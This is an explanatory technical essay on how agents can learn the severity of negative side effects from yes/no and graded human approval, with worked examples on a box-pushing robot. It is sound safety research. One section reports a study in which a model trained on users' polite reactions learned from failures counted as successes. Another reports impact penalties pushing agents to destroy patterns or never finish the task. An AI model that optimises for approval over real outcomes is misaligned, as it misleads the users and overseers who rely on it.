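# Inferring how bad a side effect is from yes/no and graded human approval

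## Side effects, approval and penalties: the background

In research on AI safety, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's action that the agent's model of its task leaves out. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car or a piece of software. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box from one place in a room to another as fast as it can. The robot's model covers everything the job requires, such as how the box moves and how long each push takes, but nobody thought to include the rug on the floor. The fastest route crosses the rug, so the robot dirties it even when it does the job perfectly as measured by time alone.

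*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, includes the real case of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Designers cannot list every such side effect beforehand, partly because their products are used in places they never saw and partly because people object to different things.

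One way to limit side effects without human judgement is to penalise the agent for any change to the world, measured against a baseline such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. Researchers call this impact regularisation, and its attraction is that the designer doesn't have to anticipate each side effect. But the amount of change is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A similar problem arose in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of grid-world tests for side effects, where the impact penalty gave agents an incentive to destroy newly formed patterns because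 doing so brought the grid closer to its starting state.

The rug's owner can make the distinction that the impact measure misses, and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second. It is harder to turn that answer into the number the robot needs to weigh the stain against the time a detour would take. Side effects are now also a concern for language-model agents that operate software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have studied these agents' side effects mostly in evaluation and less in training.

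### The task and the missing cost

The usual model of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process, which describes a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function here is the task reward $R_T(s,a)$, which the robot earns towards its assigned task by taking action $a$ in state $s$.

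In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the room is a 15-by-15 grid. A state consists of the robot's coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface in its cell. Every action takes one unit of time, so the task reward is −1 per action until the box reaches the goal. The robot therefore earns the most reward by finishing as soon as possible.

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action for every state. Its value from a given state is the reward the agent can expect to collect by following it from there:

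$$V^{\pi}(s) = R_T(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less; in these experiments it is 0.95. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. The policy that is optimal for the task reward alone sends the box across the rug, so better planning would not prevent this.

The robot starts without a second reward function, $R_N(s,a)$, which holds the penalty, and has to learn it from people. In the convention used here, $R_N$ is zero when the action has no side effect and positive when it has one, and the agent subtracts it. The robot can sense the surface type from the start, but its model attaches no penalty to any surface. If it could not tell rug from floorboards, it could not connect an objection with the thing the person objected to.

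Keeping the penalty in a function of its own has practical advantages. The part of the model that already works for the task stays as it was, with no need to test it all over again. The two functions may also have different units, for instance seconds of pushing and the price of cleaning a rug. At some point, though, the agent has to consult both. The simplest way is to add them up:

$$R(s,a) = R_T(s,a) - R_N(s,a)$$

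*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), the newest work in this line, uses such a weighted sum and sets both weights to 1 in its experiments. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead give completing the task priority over avoiding side effects, and let the agent give up only a limited amount of task reward, called the slack, to reduce them.

### Which side effects count

The formal definition gives a side effect a probability $N(\zeta,E)$ of occurring when the agent follows the trajectory $\zeta$, a sequence of states and actions, in an environment $E$. A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with $N(\zeta,E)=0$ on every trajectory it produces, and unavoidable otherwise. For example, an agent can usually avoid a rug in the middle of the room, but not one that covers the whole floor.

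Under that definition, a side effect counts as avoidable however hard it is to avoid. A stain on the rug is avoidable even if the only route that keeps the rug clean takes ten times as long. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the owner might then prefer some dirt on the rug, so a robot that avoids every avoidable side effect is not necessarily doing what its owner would like.

Severity is how bad a side effect is to the person judging it. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, an earlier abstract by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), represents severity as $\Omega(s,a)$, a number for every pair of state and action. Including the state makes sense because the same movement can be trivial in one situation and serious in another. In the robot-arm study in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, a collision with a fragile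 obstacle counted as mild when the arm was carrying a plush toy and severe when it was carrying a rigid box. Severity also varies between people, so the 2022 definition of the penalty includes a parameter for the user's tolerance. Two households with identical rugs may therefore need different penalties.

The methods that follow apply only to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as a car splashing pedestrians. They put the task first, so they are wrong for a car that fails to recognise a construction worker's hand signals, which should be taken off the road while its model is redesigned. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to suspend the service. They offer no count to support this, but it is plausible because manufacturers test thoroughly for disasters and much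 less for minor problems like splashing.

Three further conditions keep the problem tractable. The effect always follows when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state, it does not stop the agent from finishing the task, and it is visible immediately after the action. Immediacy is the most restrictive condition. Lindner and colleagues retell an example in which a robot goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind later knocks over a vase. Someone watching the robot leave would see nothing broken and might well approve. Immediacy also excludes cumulative damage that cannot be expressed as a sum over single actions, such as a rug that survives nineteen crossings and tears on the twentieth. When the effect is immediate, a person can judge one action in one state, and the agent can store the answer for that state-action pair.

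### The label, the severity and the penalty

Suppose the robot pushes the box over one corner of a rug, once, and the owner gives a thumbs-down. The thumbs-down is the label the robot receives. The severity is how bad the stain is to the owner, which the robot never observes. The penalty is the number that goes into $R_N$, and the designer's method has to produce it. All three concern the same stain, but the label doesn't determine the severity or the penalty.

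One owner has a cheap doormat and objects to any mark on it, however small. Another has an inherited carpet and objects only to real damage. If a stain on the doormat has a severity of 5 and a stain on the carpet has a severity of 10, both owners give a thumbs-down. Saisubramanian and colleagues call the doormat owner's kind of answer strict approval and the carpet owner's kind lenient approval. If a robot has no information about which kind of owner answered, it cannot infer from the thumbs-down whether the severity is 5 or 10.

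Approval doesn't determine the size of the penalty either, so the designer has to choose it. When approval is the only feedback, Saisubramanian and colleagues assign a penalty of zero to every approved action and a fixed penalty, $k$, to every disapproved one. In their experiments $k$ is the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 in the box-pushing room. That is the right penalty for the carpet but double the right one for the doormat. Setting $k=5$ would be right for the doormat but too low for the carpet. The human's disapproval is consistent with both values, and also with $k=500$.

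The 2020 abstract assumes that the agent's penalty is proportional to the severity of the side effect. The agent could then infer severity directly if people could state an exact penalty for any action, but the abstract describes this as often unrealistic and turns to approval instead. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* first converts each answer into one of the categories "none", "mild" or "severe", and then converts the category into a penalty of 0, 5 or 10. With yes/no answers, approved actions count as "none" and disapproved actions as "severe", since there is no answer for "mild". In the running example, a robot arm may knock into cardboard boxes, which is mild, or into a glass bowl, which is severe. If a person simply disapproves, both collisions receive the same penalty of 10.

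### Why the size of the penalty matters

The box-pushing room has two kinds of surface that the box can damage. Pushing the box over one is a mild side effect with a penalty of 5, and pushing it over the other is a severe side effect with a penalty of 10. Each step also has a penalty of 1. All later examples use these numbers.

These penalties are conventions, not values obtained by asking rug owners. They vary even within the 2022 paper, where a separate set of driving experiments assigns a penalty of 2 to a shallow pothole and 5 to a deep one. If the agent adds the penalties to its step count, a penalty of 5 means that avoiding one mild stain is worth up to five extra steps. If the agent keeps the two reward functions separate, as Saisubramanian and colleagues do, the absolute size of the penalties matters much less, and the agent's choices depend mainly on their ratio, which makes one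 severe stain count as much as two mild ones.

A few invented floor plans show what happens when the penalty is wrong. For simplicity, the first ignores discounting, and the robot adds penalties to step costs. The direct route takes 10 steps and crosses one cell of rug, a mild side effect, while the way round takes 14 steps and has no side effects. With a penalty of 5, crossing the rug costs 15, so the robot goes round. With a penalty of 3, crossing costs 13, so the robot crosses. Any penalty below 4 produces the same behaviour as no penalty, so a designer could collect feedback, learn a penalty, install it and see no difference.

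Now suppose the clean route takes 100 steps. With a penalty of 5, crossing totals 15 (10 steps plus the penalty), so the robot crosses. An owner who thinks avoiding one mild stain justifies five extra steps would agree with that choice. If the designer sets the penalty to 100 to be safe, crossing totals 110 and the robot takes the clean route. It then takes 90 extra steps to prevent a stain that justified only five.

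The problem is worse when the robot can't avoid the rug. Suppose the rug runs from wall to wall between the box and the goal, one cell deep, and the robot meets it on the fifth of ten steps. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the experiments, a robot that stands still for ever loses 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Taking the ten steps to the goal loses about 8, plus the rug penalty, which is discounted to about 81 per cent because it comes four steps into the future. At a penalty of 10, the total loss is about 16 and the robot delivers the box. At 15, the total is slightly above 20, so the best policy is to stand still and never deliver the box.

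Impact penalties have also worked against the task in experiments. In *SafeLife 1.0*, training with a penalty almost always lowered task performance, and some agents reached the 1,000-step limit without finishing a level. The paper attributes this to agents having become too conservative or being too inept, but run length alone cannot separate the two. Some of the lost performance arguably comes from penalising changes that nobody minds. A penalty learned from people should penalise fewer of these changes, but it still needs a scale.

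Finding the right penalty weight by trial and error can be unsafe. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the natural procedure, which is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task, hopefully without causing harm. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be very narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may skip that range, so that the agent goes from doing nothing to causing damage.

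## What a thumbs-down reveals about severity

If the owner of the rug is perfectly consistent, she gives a thumbs-down exactly when a side effect's severity $s$ exceeds her disapproval threshold $t$. A single thumbs-down therefore sets a lower limit on the severity but no upper limit.

Asking her again doesn't help, because a perfectly consistent owner repeats herself. Real people are less consistent. They look more or less closely, or they are in a better or worse mood, and this turns out to be useful. The model adds a random error $\varepsilon$ to the severity each time she judges, and she disapproves when $s + \varepsilon > t$. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

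$$P(\text{disapprove}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. At the threshold she disapproves half the time. Since $\Phi(0.5)$ is about 0.69, a side effect that she rejects 69 per cent of the time lies half a standard deviation above her threshold. So a designer with enough labels can run the formula backwards, from a disapproval rate to a distance.

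If her threshold is 4 and her standard deviation is 2, the mild stain, with a severity of 5, is half a standard deviation above the threshold, and she disapproves of it 69 per cent of the time. The severe stain, at 10, is three standard deviations above the threshold, and she disapproves of it 99.87 per cent of the time. If she judges the mild stain a hundred times and rejects it 69 times, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its severity runs from about 4.5 to 5.6, so yes/no answers can give a fairly precise estimate here.

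That calculation treats the hundred answers as independent. If she remembers her first answer and sticks to it, the other ninety-nine add almost nothing.

### The unit and the zero point

The calculation also used the values of $t$ and $\sigma$, which the robot does not have. Disapproval rates depend only on $(s-t)/\sigma$, so they stay the same if the severities, threshold and standard deviation all double, or if the severities and threshold both rise by 100. The labels therefore fit severities of 5 and 10 with a threshold of 4 as well as they fit severities of 105 and 110 with a threshold of 104. The severe stain is twice as bad as the mild one in the first case, but only 5 per cent worse in the second. An agent that keeps its penalties separate from its task reward depends mainly on this ratio between severities.

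The labels do determine relative distance from the threshold. The severe stain is six times as far above it as the mild one, whatever the scale.

An action with no side effect can supply the missing zero, since its severity is 0 by definition. Suppose the owner mistakenly disapproves of 2.3 per cent of clean deliveries. Then $\Phi(-t/\sigma) = 0.023$, which puts the threshold two standard deviations above zero. The mild stain comes out at 2.5 standard deviations and the severe one at 5, which recovers the ratio of two. But this works only if she sometimes disapproves of clean deliveries. If she approves of fifty out of fifty, the designer learns only (at 95 per cent confidence) that the threshold is at least about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. The unit is also still the owner's own inconsistency, and the designer can't use her answers to convert it into steps or euros.

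When labels come from many people, it is also unclear whether they differ because people have different standards or because each person's answers vary. Suppose a hundred owners each judge the stain once and 69 disapprove. The stain might be half a standard deviation past every owner's threshold, so that each would object 69 per cent of the time, or 69 owners might always object and 31 never. Both cases give the same pooled labels, but asking everyone twice would distinguish them, because a person's two answers would agree only 57 per cent of the time in the first case and always in the second.

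If thresholds vary between people according to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the pooled rate is

$$P(\text{disapprove}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right)$$

Differences between people therefore have the same effect as extra noise. If the mean threshold stays at 4 and $\tau$ is about 5.7, the combined spread is 6 instead of 2, and the severe stain draws 84 per cent disapproval. A designer who overlooked the variation between owners would estimate the stain's severity at 6 when it is 10.

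Severity differs between people as well, and with one label per person, we cannot tell whether someone finds the stain worse or is a stricter rater who objects at a lower severity. One person's threshold for objecting can also shift. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists a person's background, the task and the moment in the interaction as influences on feedback, and finds that current methods often leave these out.

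### How much information a yes/no label holds

The severe stain's 99.87 per cent disapproval rate is close to the worst a designer could get for estimating severity, even though it looks like strong evidence.

Fisher information makes this exact. It measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity: with many observations, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total information. For a yes/no answer with probability $p$ of a yes, the information about $s$ is $(dp/ds)^2 / (p(1-p))$. In the threshold model the slope $dp/ds$ is $\varphi(z)/\sigma$, where $z = (s-t)/\sigma$ and $\varphi$ is the normal density, so

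$$I_{\text{label}}(s) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\sigma^2\,\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}$$

For comparison, imagine that the owner could report the noisy severity $s+\varepsilon$ itself, as a number. Each such report would hold information $1/\sigma^2$. Dividing one by the other removes $\sigma$ and leaves the share of the information that survives when she reduces her impression to a yes or a no:

$$e(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}$$

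At the threshold, $\varphi(0)^2$ is $1/(2\pi)$ and the denominator is $1/4$, so the share is $2/\pi$, or about 64 per cent, and it falls rapidly further from the threshold.

| Severity above threshold, in standard deviations | Disapproval rate | Information relative to the noisy severity | Labels needed to estimate severity to within a quarter of a standard deviation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
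| 0 | 50% | 64% | about 25 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | about 36 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | about 120 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 1.5% | about 1,100 |

Sixteen numerical reports would give the same precision at any distance. The label counts assume the designer already knows $t$ and $\sigma$, so in practice they are too low.

Near the threshold between yes and no, a small increase in severity changes many answers. Three standard deviations above it, nearly all answers are no, and making the effect worse changes very few of them. Yes/no labels are therefore most informative about borderline effects and least informative about the worst ones. A scale with several cut-points helps because some of its thresholds are at higher severities.

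Suppose the owner disapproves 20 times out of 20. If her true disapproval rate is $p$, this result has probability $p^{20}$, which is above 5 per cent when $p$ is at least 0.86. So at 95 per cent confidence her disapproval rate is at least 0.86, and the severity is at least 1.08 standard deviations above the threshold, or at least 6.2 for the owner in the example. There is no upper limit, because a severity of 10 fits the twenty answers very well and a severity of 10,000 fits them slightly better.

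More labels raise the lower limit on severity slowly. If all of 100 labels are disapprovals, the limit is 1.9 standard deviations, and if all of 1,000 are, it is 2.75. A designer can get a finite estimate by starting from a prior distribution over severities, but the labels no longer distinguish between severities past about three standard deviations, so the prior alone determines the upper part of the estimate.

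Even this analysis assumes that the errors are normally distributed in the tails, where nobody can check. If they instead follow a logistic distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails, a rate of 99.87 per cent corresponds to a severity of 11.3 rather than 10. At 69 per cent, the severity changes only from 5 to 4.9.

Accidental button presses distort severity estimates more. If the owner presses the wrong button once in a hundred times, the severe stain draws 98.9 per cent disapproval and a side effect of unlimited severity draws 99 per cent. A designer who ignores these mistakes would estimate the two severities at about 8.6 and 8.7.

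### What people mean when they disapprove

So far we have assumed that the owner reacts only to damage. Researchers who train agents from human feedback have made quite different assumptions about what a thumbs-down means, and most of these make it an even weaker indicator of severity.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) treats feedback as a number attached to the agent's last few actions. Its method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict that number and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone distinguish this feedback from an ordinary reward because the trainer has already considered the later consequences, so the agent doesn't have to add up future feedback.

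Taken at face value, a thumbs-up counts as +1 and every thumbs-down as −1. Over many labels, the mild stain averages −0.38, while the severe one averages −1.00, as does a stain of severity 20.

This is not a problem for TAMER, which only needs its predictions to be in the right order, so that the agent prefers the action the trainer prefers. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, similarly define approval as higher for the action the person would rather see, taking long-term consequences into account, and assume nothing about how much higher. Order is enough to choose the next action, but not to decide whether a clean rug is worth four extra steps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still interprets evaluative ratings literally, setting the reward of the behaviour equal to the score.

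The zero point of people's feedback shifts with the behavior they have already seen. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain green cells. Participants responded to each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats), with "do nothing" at zero. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the passable route, which avoids the green cells but is longer than necessary. Average feedback on the first step of that round was +9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

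MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the agent usually does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state, as in the last section, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its usual policy afterwards. The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the feedback directly to make an action more or less likely. On this account, a thumbs-down means the action was worse than what the agent usually does. For example, a robot might dirty the rug, which is damage of severity 5. If it normally causes damage of severity 10, the advantage is +5 and the owner approves. If it normally causes no damage, the advantage is −5 and she disapproves. The threshold for approval moves with the robot's past behaviour, so labels from early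 and late in training shouldn't be placed on the same scale.

According to the formula, once the robot crosses the rug every time, crossing has an advantage of zero, and the owner should stop objecting even though the stain is as bad as ever. The experiment suggests that people don't follow the formula this strictly. Participants whose dog had been passable all along still punished it for repeating the same behavior, which had an advantage of roughly zero. The evidence for a moving zero point is good, but the evidence that feedback equals the advantage is weaker.

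COACH also doesn't need the feedback to be exact. In the later version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), feedback is −1, 0 or 1 and sets only the direction of the change. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of the algorithm converges when trainers report the exact advantage. In either case, the agent learns how to behave but never estimates how bad the stain was.

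In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, dropped the idea of feedback as a quantity altogether. They treat it as a label, "right" or "wrong", on whether the action was optimal. If a person labels correctly with probability $C$, and $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

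With $C = 0.8$, one "wrong" lowers this to 20 per cent and three lower it to 1.5 per cent. Extra thumbs-downs make the agent more certain that the action is a mistake, but not more certain of how bad the mistake is. The formula also uses the same $C$ for every action. That cannot be right under the threshold model, because people are nearly unanimous about terrible effects and split over marginal ones. This difference in agreement is the only information about severity in the labels.

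Griffith and colleagues' experiments, which used a simulated teacher, also show how arbitrary it is to turn such labels into rewards. They compared their own method with one that adds a fixed reward for "right" and subtracts it for "wrong", trying amounts of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The best amount was 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger, although both games deduct 500 points for losing. Their own method needs no such amount. It multiplies the probability that an action is optimal according to the labels by the probability that it is optimal according to the game's own reward, and the assumed value of $C$ determines how much the labels count. This is enough to choose an action, but it doesn't produce a penalty for a mistake.

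Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that some methods remove an action once a person has called it bad. That amounts to an infinite penalty. If the rug runs from wall to wall, one thumbs-down for crossing it would keep the robot from ever delivering the box.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, come closest to giving the label a scale. They model all feedback as a choice by someone who usually, but not always, picks the better option. A reward is a choice in favour of what the robot did, $\xi_R$, and a punishment is a choice in favour of what the person had expected it to do, $\xi_{\text{exp}}$. The probability of a punishment is

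$$P(-1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\beta\,[\,r(\xi_{\text{exp}}) - r(\xi_R)\,]\right)}$$

where $r$ is the total reward of a course of behaviour and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable person. This is a threshold model with logistic errors, and as $\beta$ grows it shrinks to the bare inequality $r(\xi_{\text{exp}}) \geq r(\xi_R)$.

The threshold now has a meaning: it is the number of extra steps in the route the owner expected. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and leaves a stain, while the way round takes 14 steps and leaves none. If she expected the way round, her thumbs-down means that 10 steps plus the stain are worse than 14 steps, so the severity is above 4, measured in steps. If the clean route takes 100 steps and she still expected the robot to use it, the severity is above 90. But if she hadn't noticed that the rug was in the way and expected a clean delivery in 10 steps,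 her thumbs-down means only that the severity is above zero. This model gives the robot a unit and a zero point if it knows what she expected, which it normally doesn't. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk with unstated options.

The remaining possibility is that people use punishment to teach, and count on the learner to work out the lesson. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants saw 24 dogs each make a single move on a small grid with a path, a garden and a house. The dogs were supposed to follow the path to the house and stay out of the garden. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a dog interested only in treats could exploit by walking in circles. One loop through the garden and back to the start earned such a dog +1.20 on average, on a scale where a single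 response runs from −1 to 1. This pattern makes sense if people meant the feedback to tell the dog which moves were correct, rather than as a reward to collect.

As a message, a thumbs-down means roughly "not like that", and it can follow a step that harms nothing. A harsher punishment is also a doubtful sign of worse damage. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sets of labels on the slider, one physical (from a shock to a biscuit) and one verbal (from a harsh scolding to strong praise), and people used the two scales in much the same way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, provided it communicates.

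Participants in the 2019 study also used different rules for giving feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen responded to the type of place the dog moved to, so they rewarded a step onto the path even when it led away from the house. If we converted both groups' answers into thumbs and pooled them, about 48 per cent of them would disapprove of a harmless step in the wrong direction. The threshold model would place that step almost exactly at the threshold, as a borderline side effect, even though it did no damage and hardly any participants were undecided.

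Recent work has done little to decide between these accounts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, agrees with the view that human feedback is not a reward, but it relies on the older experiments. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports new data from people, who often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned about the same reward from the environment. Their ratings were therefore not a copy of the environment's reward, but this result fits nearly every other interpretation. The same paper cites a review of learning from human preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tried on anyone besides their authors. For side effects, the safest course is to treat a thumbs-down as evidence that something was wrong with the action, and to establish separately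 whether the problem was damage.

### Silence and politeness

Most of the time a robot gets no feedback, and that silence may not mean approval. Knox and Stone's agent learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left satisfied. Griffith and colleagues likewise give their simulated teacher a fixed probability of responding, whatever the agent did.

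Under the threshold model, recording unseen deliveries as approved would make the robot underestimate severity. Suppose the owner is out for half of the deliveries and the robot records those as approved. She rejects the severe stain almost every time she sees it, so its disapproval rate would be 50 per cent, which would put its severity at her threshold of 4 instead of 10. If she saw only one delivery in ten, the rate would be 10 per cent and the estimate would fall to about 1.4, making the severe stain look milder than the mild one.

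With language models, the ambiguous case is a user who moves on without comment. *WildReward* (2026) extracts training signals from real conversations, and its labelling guide classes "Okay, next question" as neutral or unclear. The guide also allows labellers to score the answer's quality themselves, in which case the label no longer comes from the user.

Politeness is harder to handle because it looks like a verdict. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) measured what happens when a model learns from politeness. The model, which is small enough to run on a phone, handles 30 tasks a day and trains each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes. In most of the experiments, the tasks were purchases in a simulated online shop, and the score was the average quality of purchases on held-out requests, out of 100. When the true outcome determined which attempts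 were accepted, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

Kongsilp then replaced the true outcome with a separate model that reads the user's reaction. The simulated users behaved somewhat like real ones, so they sometimes thanked the assistant warmly and gave up. In one case, a user wanted loafers, the assistant bought nothing, and the user thanked it for trying and left. The model gave that reaction the top score. In three of five runs, one to three such lessons on the first night were enough to bring the score down to 3 or less, and it never recovered.

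An improved reading model first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On reactions recorded earlier, it misread 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8 per cent for its predecessor. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since Kongsilp built the new model after seeing the failure and put a nearly identical example in its labelling guide. Because the new model was more cautious, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent compared with 70. Four of five runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, but they were learning from only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline.

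Correctly reading people's reactions did not reveal failures they couldn't see. In a customer-service simulation, the outcome was stored in a database that the customer never saw. Customers sincerely thanked the assistant after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The reading model correctly classified them as satisfied, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures.

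The study used only simulated users and measured success and failure, not the severity of damage. But the last result applies to side effects with little change. The rug's owner compares the damage she can see with her threshold. If the box is covering the stain when she gives a thumbs-up, her approval is honest, but we can't infer from it how bad the stain is.

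## Building a penalty from yes/no labels

A thumbs-down gives little information about how bad a side effect is, but a robot can still use it in planning once someone converts it into a numerical penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this in 2020 and tested it at length in 2022.

The robot picks a state and an action at random, such as pushing the box east from a certain cell, and asks a person whether that is acceptable. It never asks about the same pair twice, and it stops after a fixed number of questions. It records approval as 0 and disapproval as the fixed penalty $k$. It then trains a model on these records to predict the penalty for any state and action, including those nobody has judged, puts the predictions into $R_N$, and plans its route again.

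The predictive model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the examples into groups by their features, such as whether the robot is pushing the box. For a new case, it predicts the average label of the matching group. The forest averages its trees' predictions. Saisubramanian and colleagues choose the forest's settings by trying random combinations and keeping the one with the smallest squared error on examples held back from training. They note that any other regression method would work.

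In the box-pushing room, the forest learns from two features: whether the robot is pushing the box, and which of three surface types it is on. These give six combinations in a room of 225 cells. Because the features leave out the robot's coordinates, an answer about one cell of rug also applies to the rest of that rug, and the forest can learn a lot from a few hundred answers.

A model that minimises squared error predicts averages. Since every label is either 0 or $k$, the learned penalty for a combination of features $x$ is roughly

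$$\hat{R}_N(x) \approx k \times P(\text{disapprove} \mid x)$$

so the severity of the effect enters only through how often people object to it.

The experiments set $k$ to the largest penalty in the problem, which a designer with a real rug wouldn't know. The choice of $k$ doesn't affect the robot's route in these experiments, because the robot keeps the penalty separate from the task reward. Doubling $k$ doubles the learned penalty of every route, so the routes' ranking by penalty stays the same.

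### Strict and lenient approval

Strict raters object to every side effect and lenient raters only to severe ones, and the designer of the experiment decides where "severe" begins. In the box-pushing room the two rules produce these penalties:

| Effect of one push | True penalty | Learned from strict approval | Learned from lenient approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 5 | 10 | 0 |
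| Severe | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Strict approval puts mild and severe effects at the same level, while lenient approval puts mild effects at the same level as no effect.

Suppose two routes to the goal are equally long. One crosses three cells where pushing the box has a mild side effect, and its true penalty is 15. The other crosses two cells where the side effect is severe, and its true penalty is 20. A robot trained on strict approval estimates these penalties as 30 and 20, so it takes the severe route and does more damage. A robot trained on lenient approval estimates them as 0 and 20 and correctly takes the mild route.

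With strict approval, the robot only counts damaged cells. If one route has $m$ mild cells and the other has $n$ severe ones, the mild route does less damage whenever $m$ is below $2n$, but the robot chooses it only when $m$ is below $n$. It therefore chooses wrongly whenever $m$ is between $n$ and $2n$, whatever the value of $k$.

Lenient approval gave the right answer here partly by luck, because it leads the robot to accept any number of mild stains to avoid one severe one. If the mild route had crossed five cells, its true penalty would have been 25, but the robot would still have expected a penalty of 0 and taken it.

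Lenient labels also give the robot no reason to avoid a mild stain. In the earlier floor plan, the direct route took 10 steps and crossed one mild cell, and the clean route took 14. Under the true penalty, the robot takes the clean route. Under lenient labels, the mild cell adds no penalty to the direct route's 10 steps, so the robot drives over the rug. Giving the robot a slack of four steps doesn't help, because both routes have a learned penalty of zero and the robot settles ties in favour of the task.

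Strict labels give the right result in this case because they raise the direct route's total to 20. But when the detour is longer, the strict penalty can be too large. If the clean route takes 18 steps, it is eight steps longer than the direct route, which is too far to go to avoid a stain only as bad as five extra steps. A robot that adds a strict penalty of 10 to its step count still takes the detour, because 18 is less than 20.

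So the better labeling rule depends on the floor plan. Strict labels are enough when there is a short, clean route, and lenient labels are better when the robot has to choose between a few severe stains and a moderate number of mild ones. A designer who collects yes/no labels from real owners can't choose the rule, because each owner has her own threshold.

### What the experiments found

The 2022 paper tests the procedure on box pushing and on a simulated car that has to reach a destination. The car can drive slowly, at a cost of 2 per move, or fast, at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water. This is a severe side effect with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby, and a mild one with a penalty of 5 if they aren't. Both problems use 15-by-15 grids with five layouts, and the results are averages over 100 trials of planning and execution. The tests allow up to 7,000 questions.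 The answers follow the strict and lenient rules exactly, so the tests don't include the wavering, mistaken or polite feedback described in the last section.

When the side effects were avoidable, strict approval substantially reduced damage after 500 questions, as did a method in which the person states the exact penalty for each action. This is expected, because an agent that can avoid every side effect doesn't need to know how bad each one is. Strict labels give every harmful action a positive penalty and every harmless one a penalty of zero, so the route with the lowest learned penalty contains no harmful actions.

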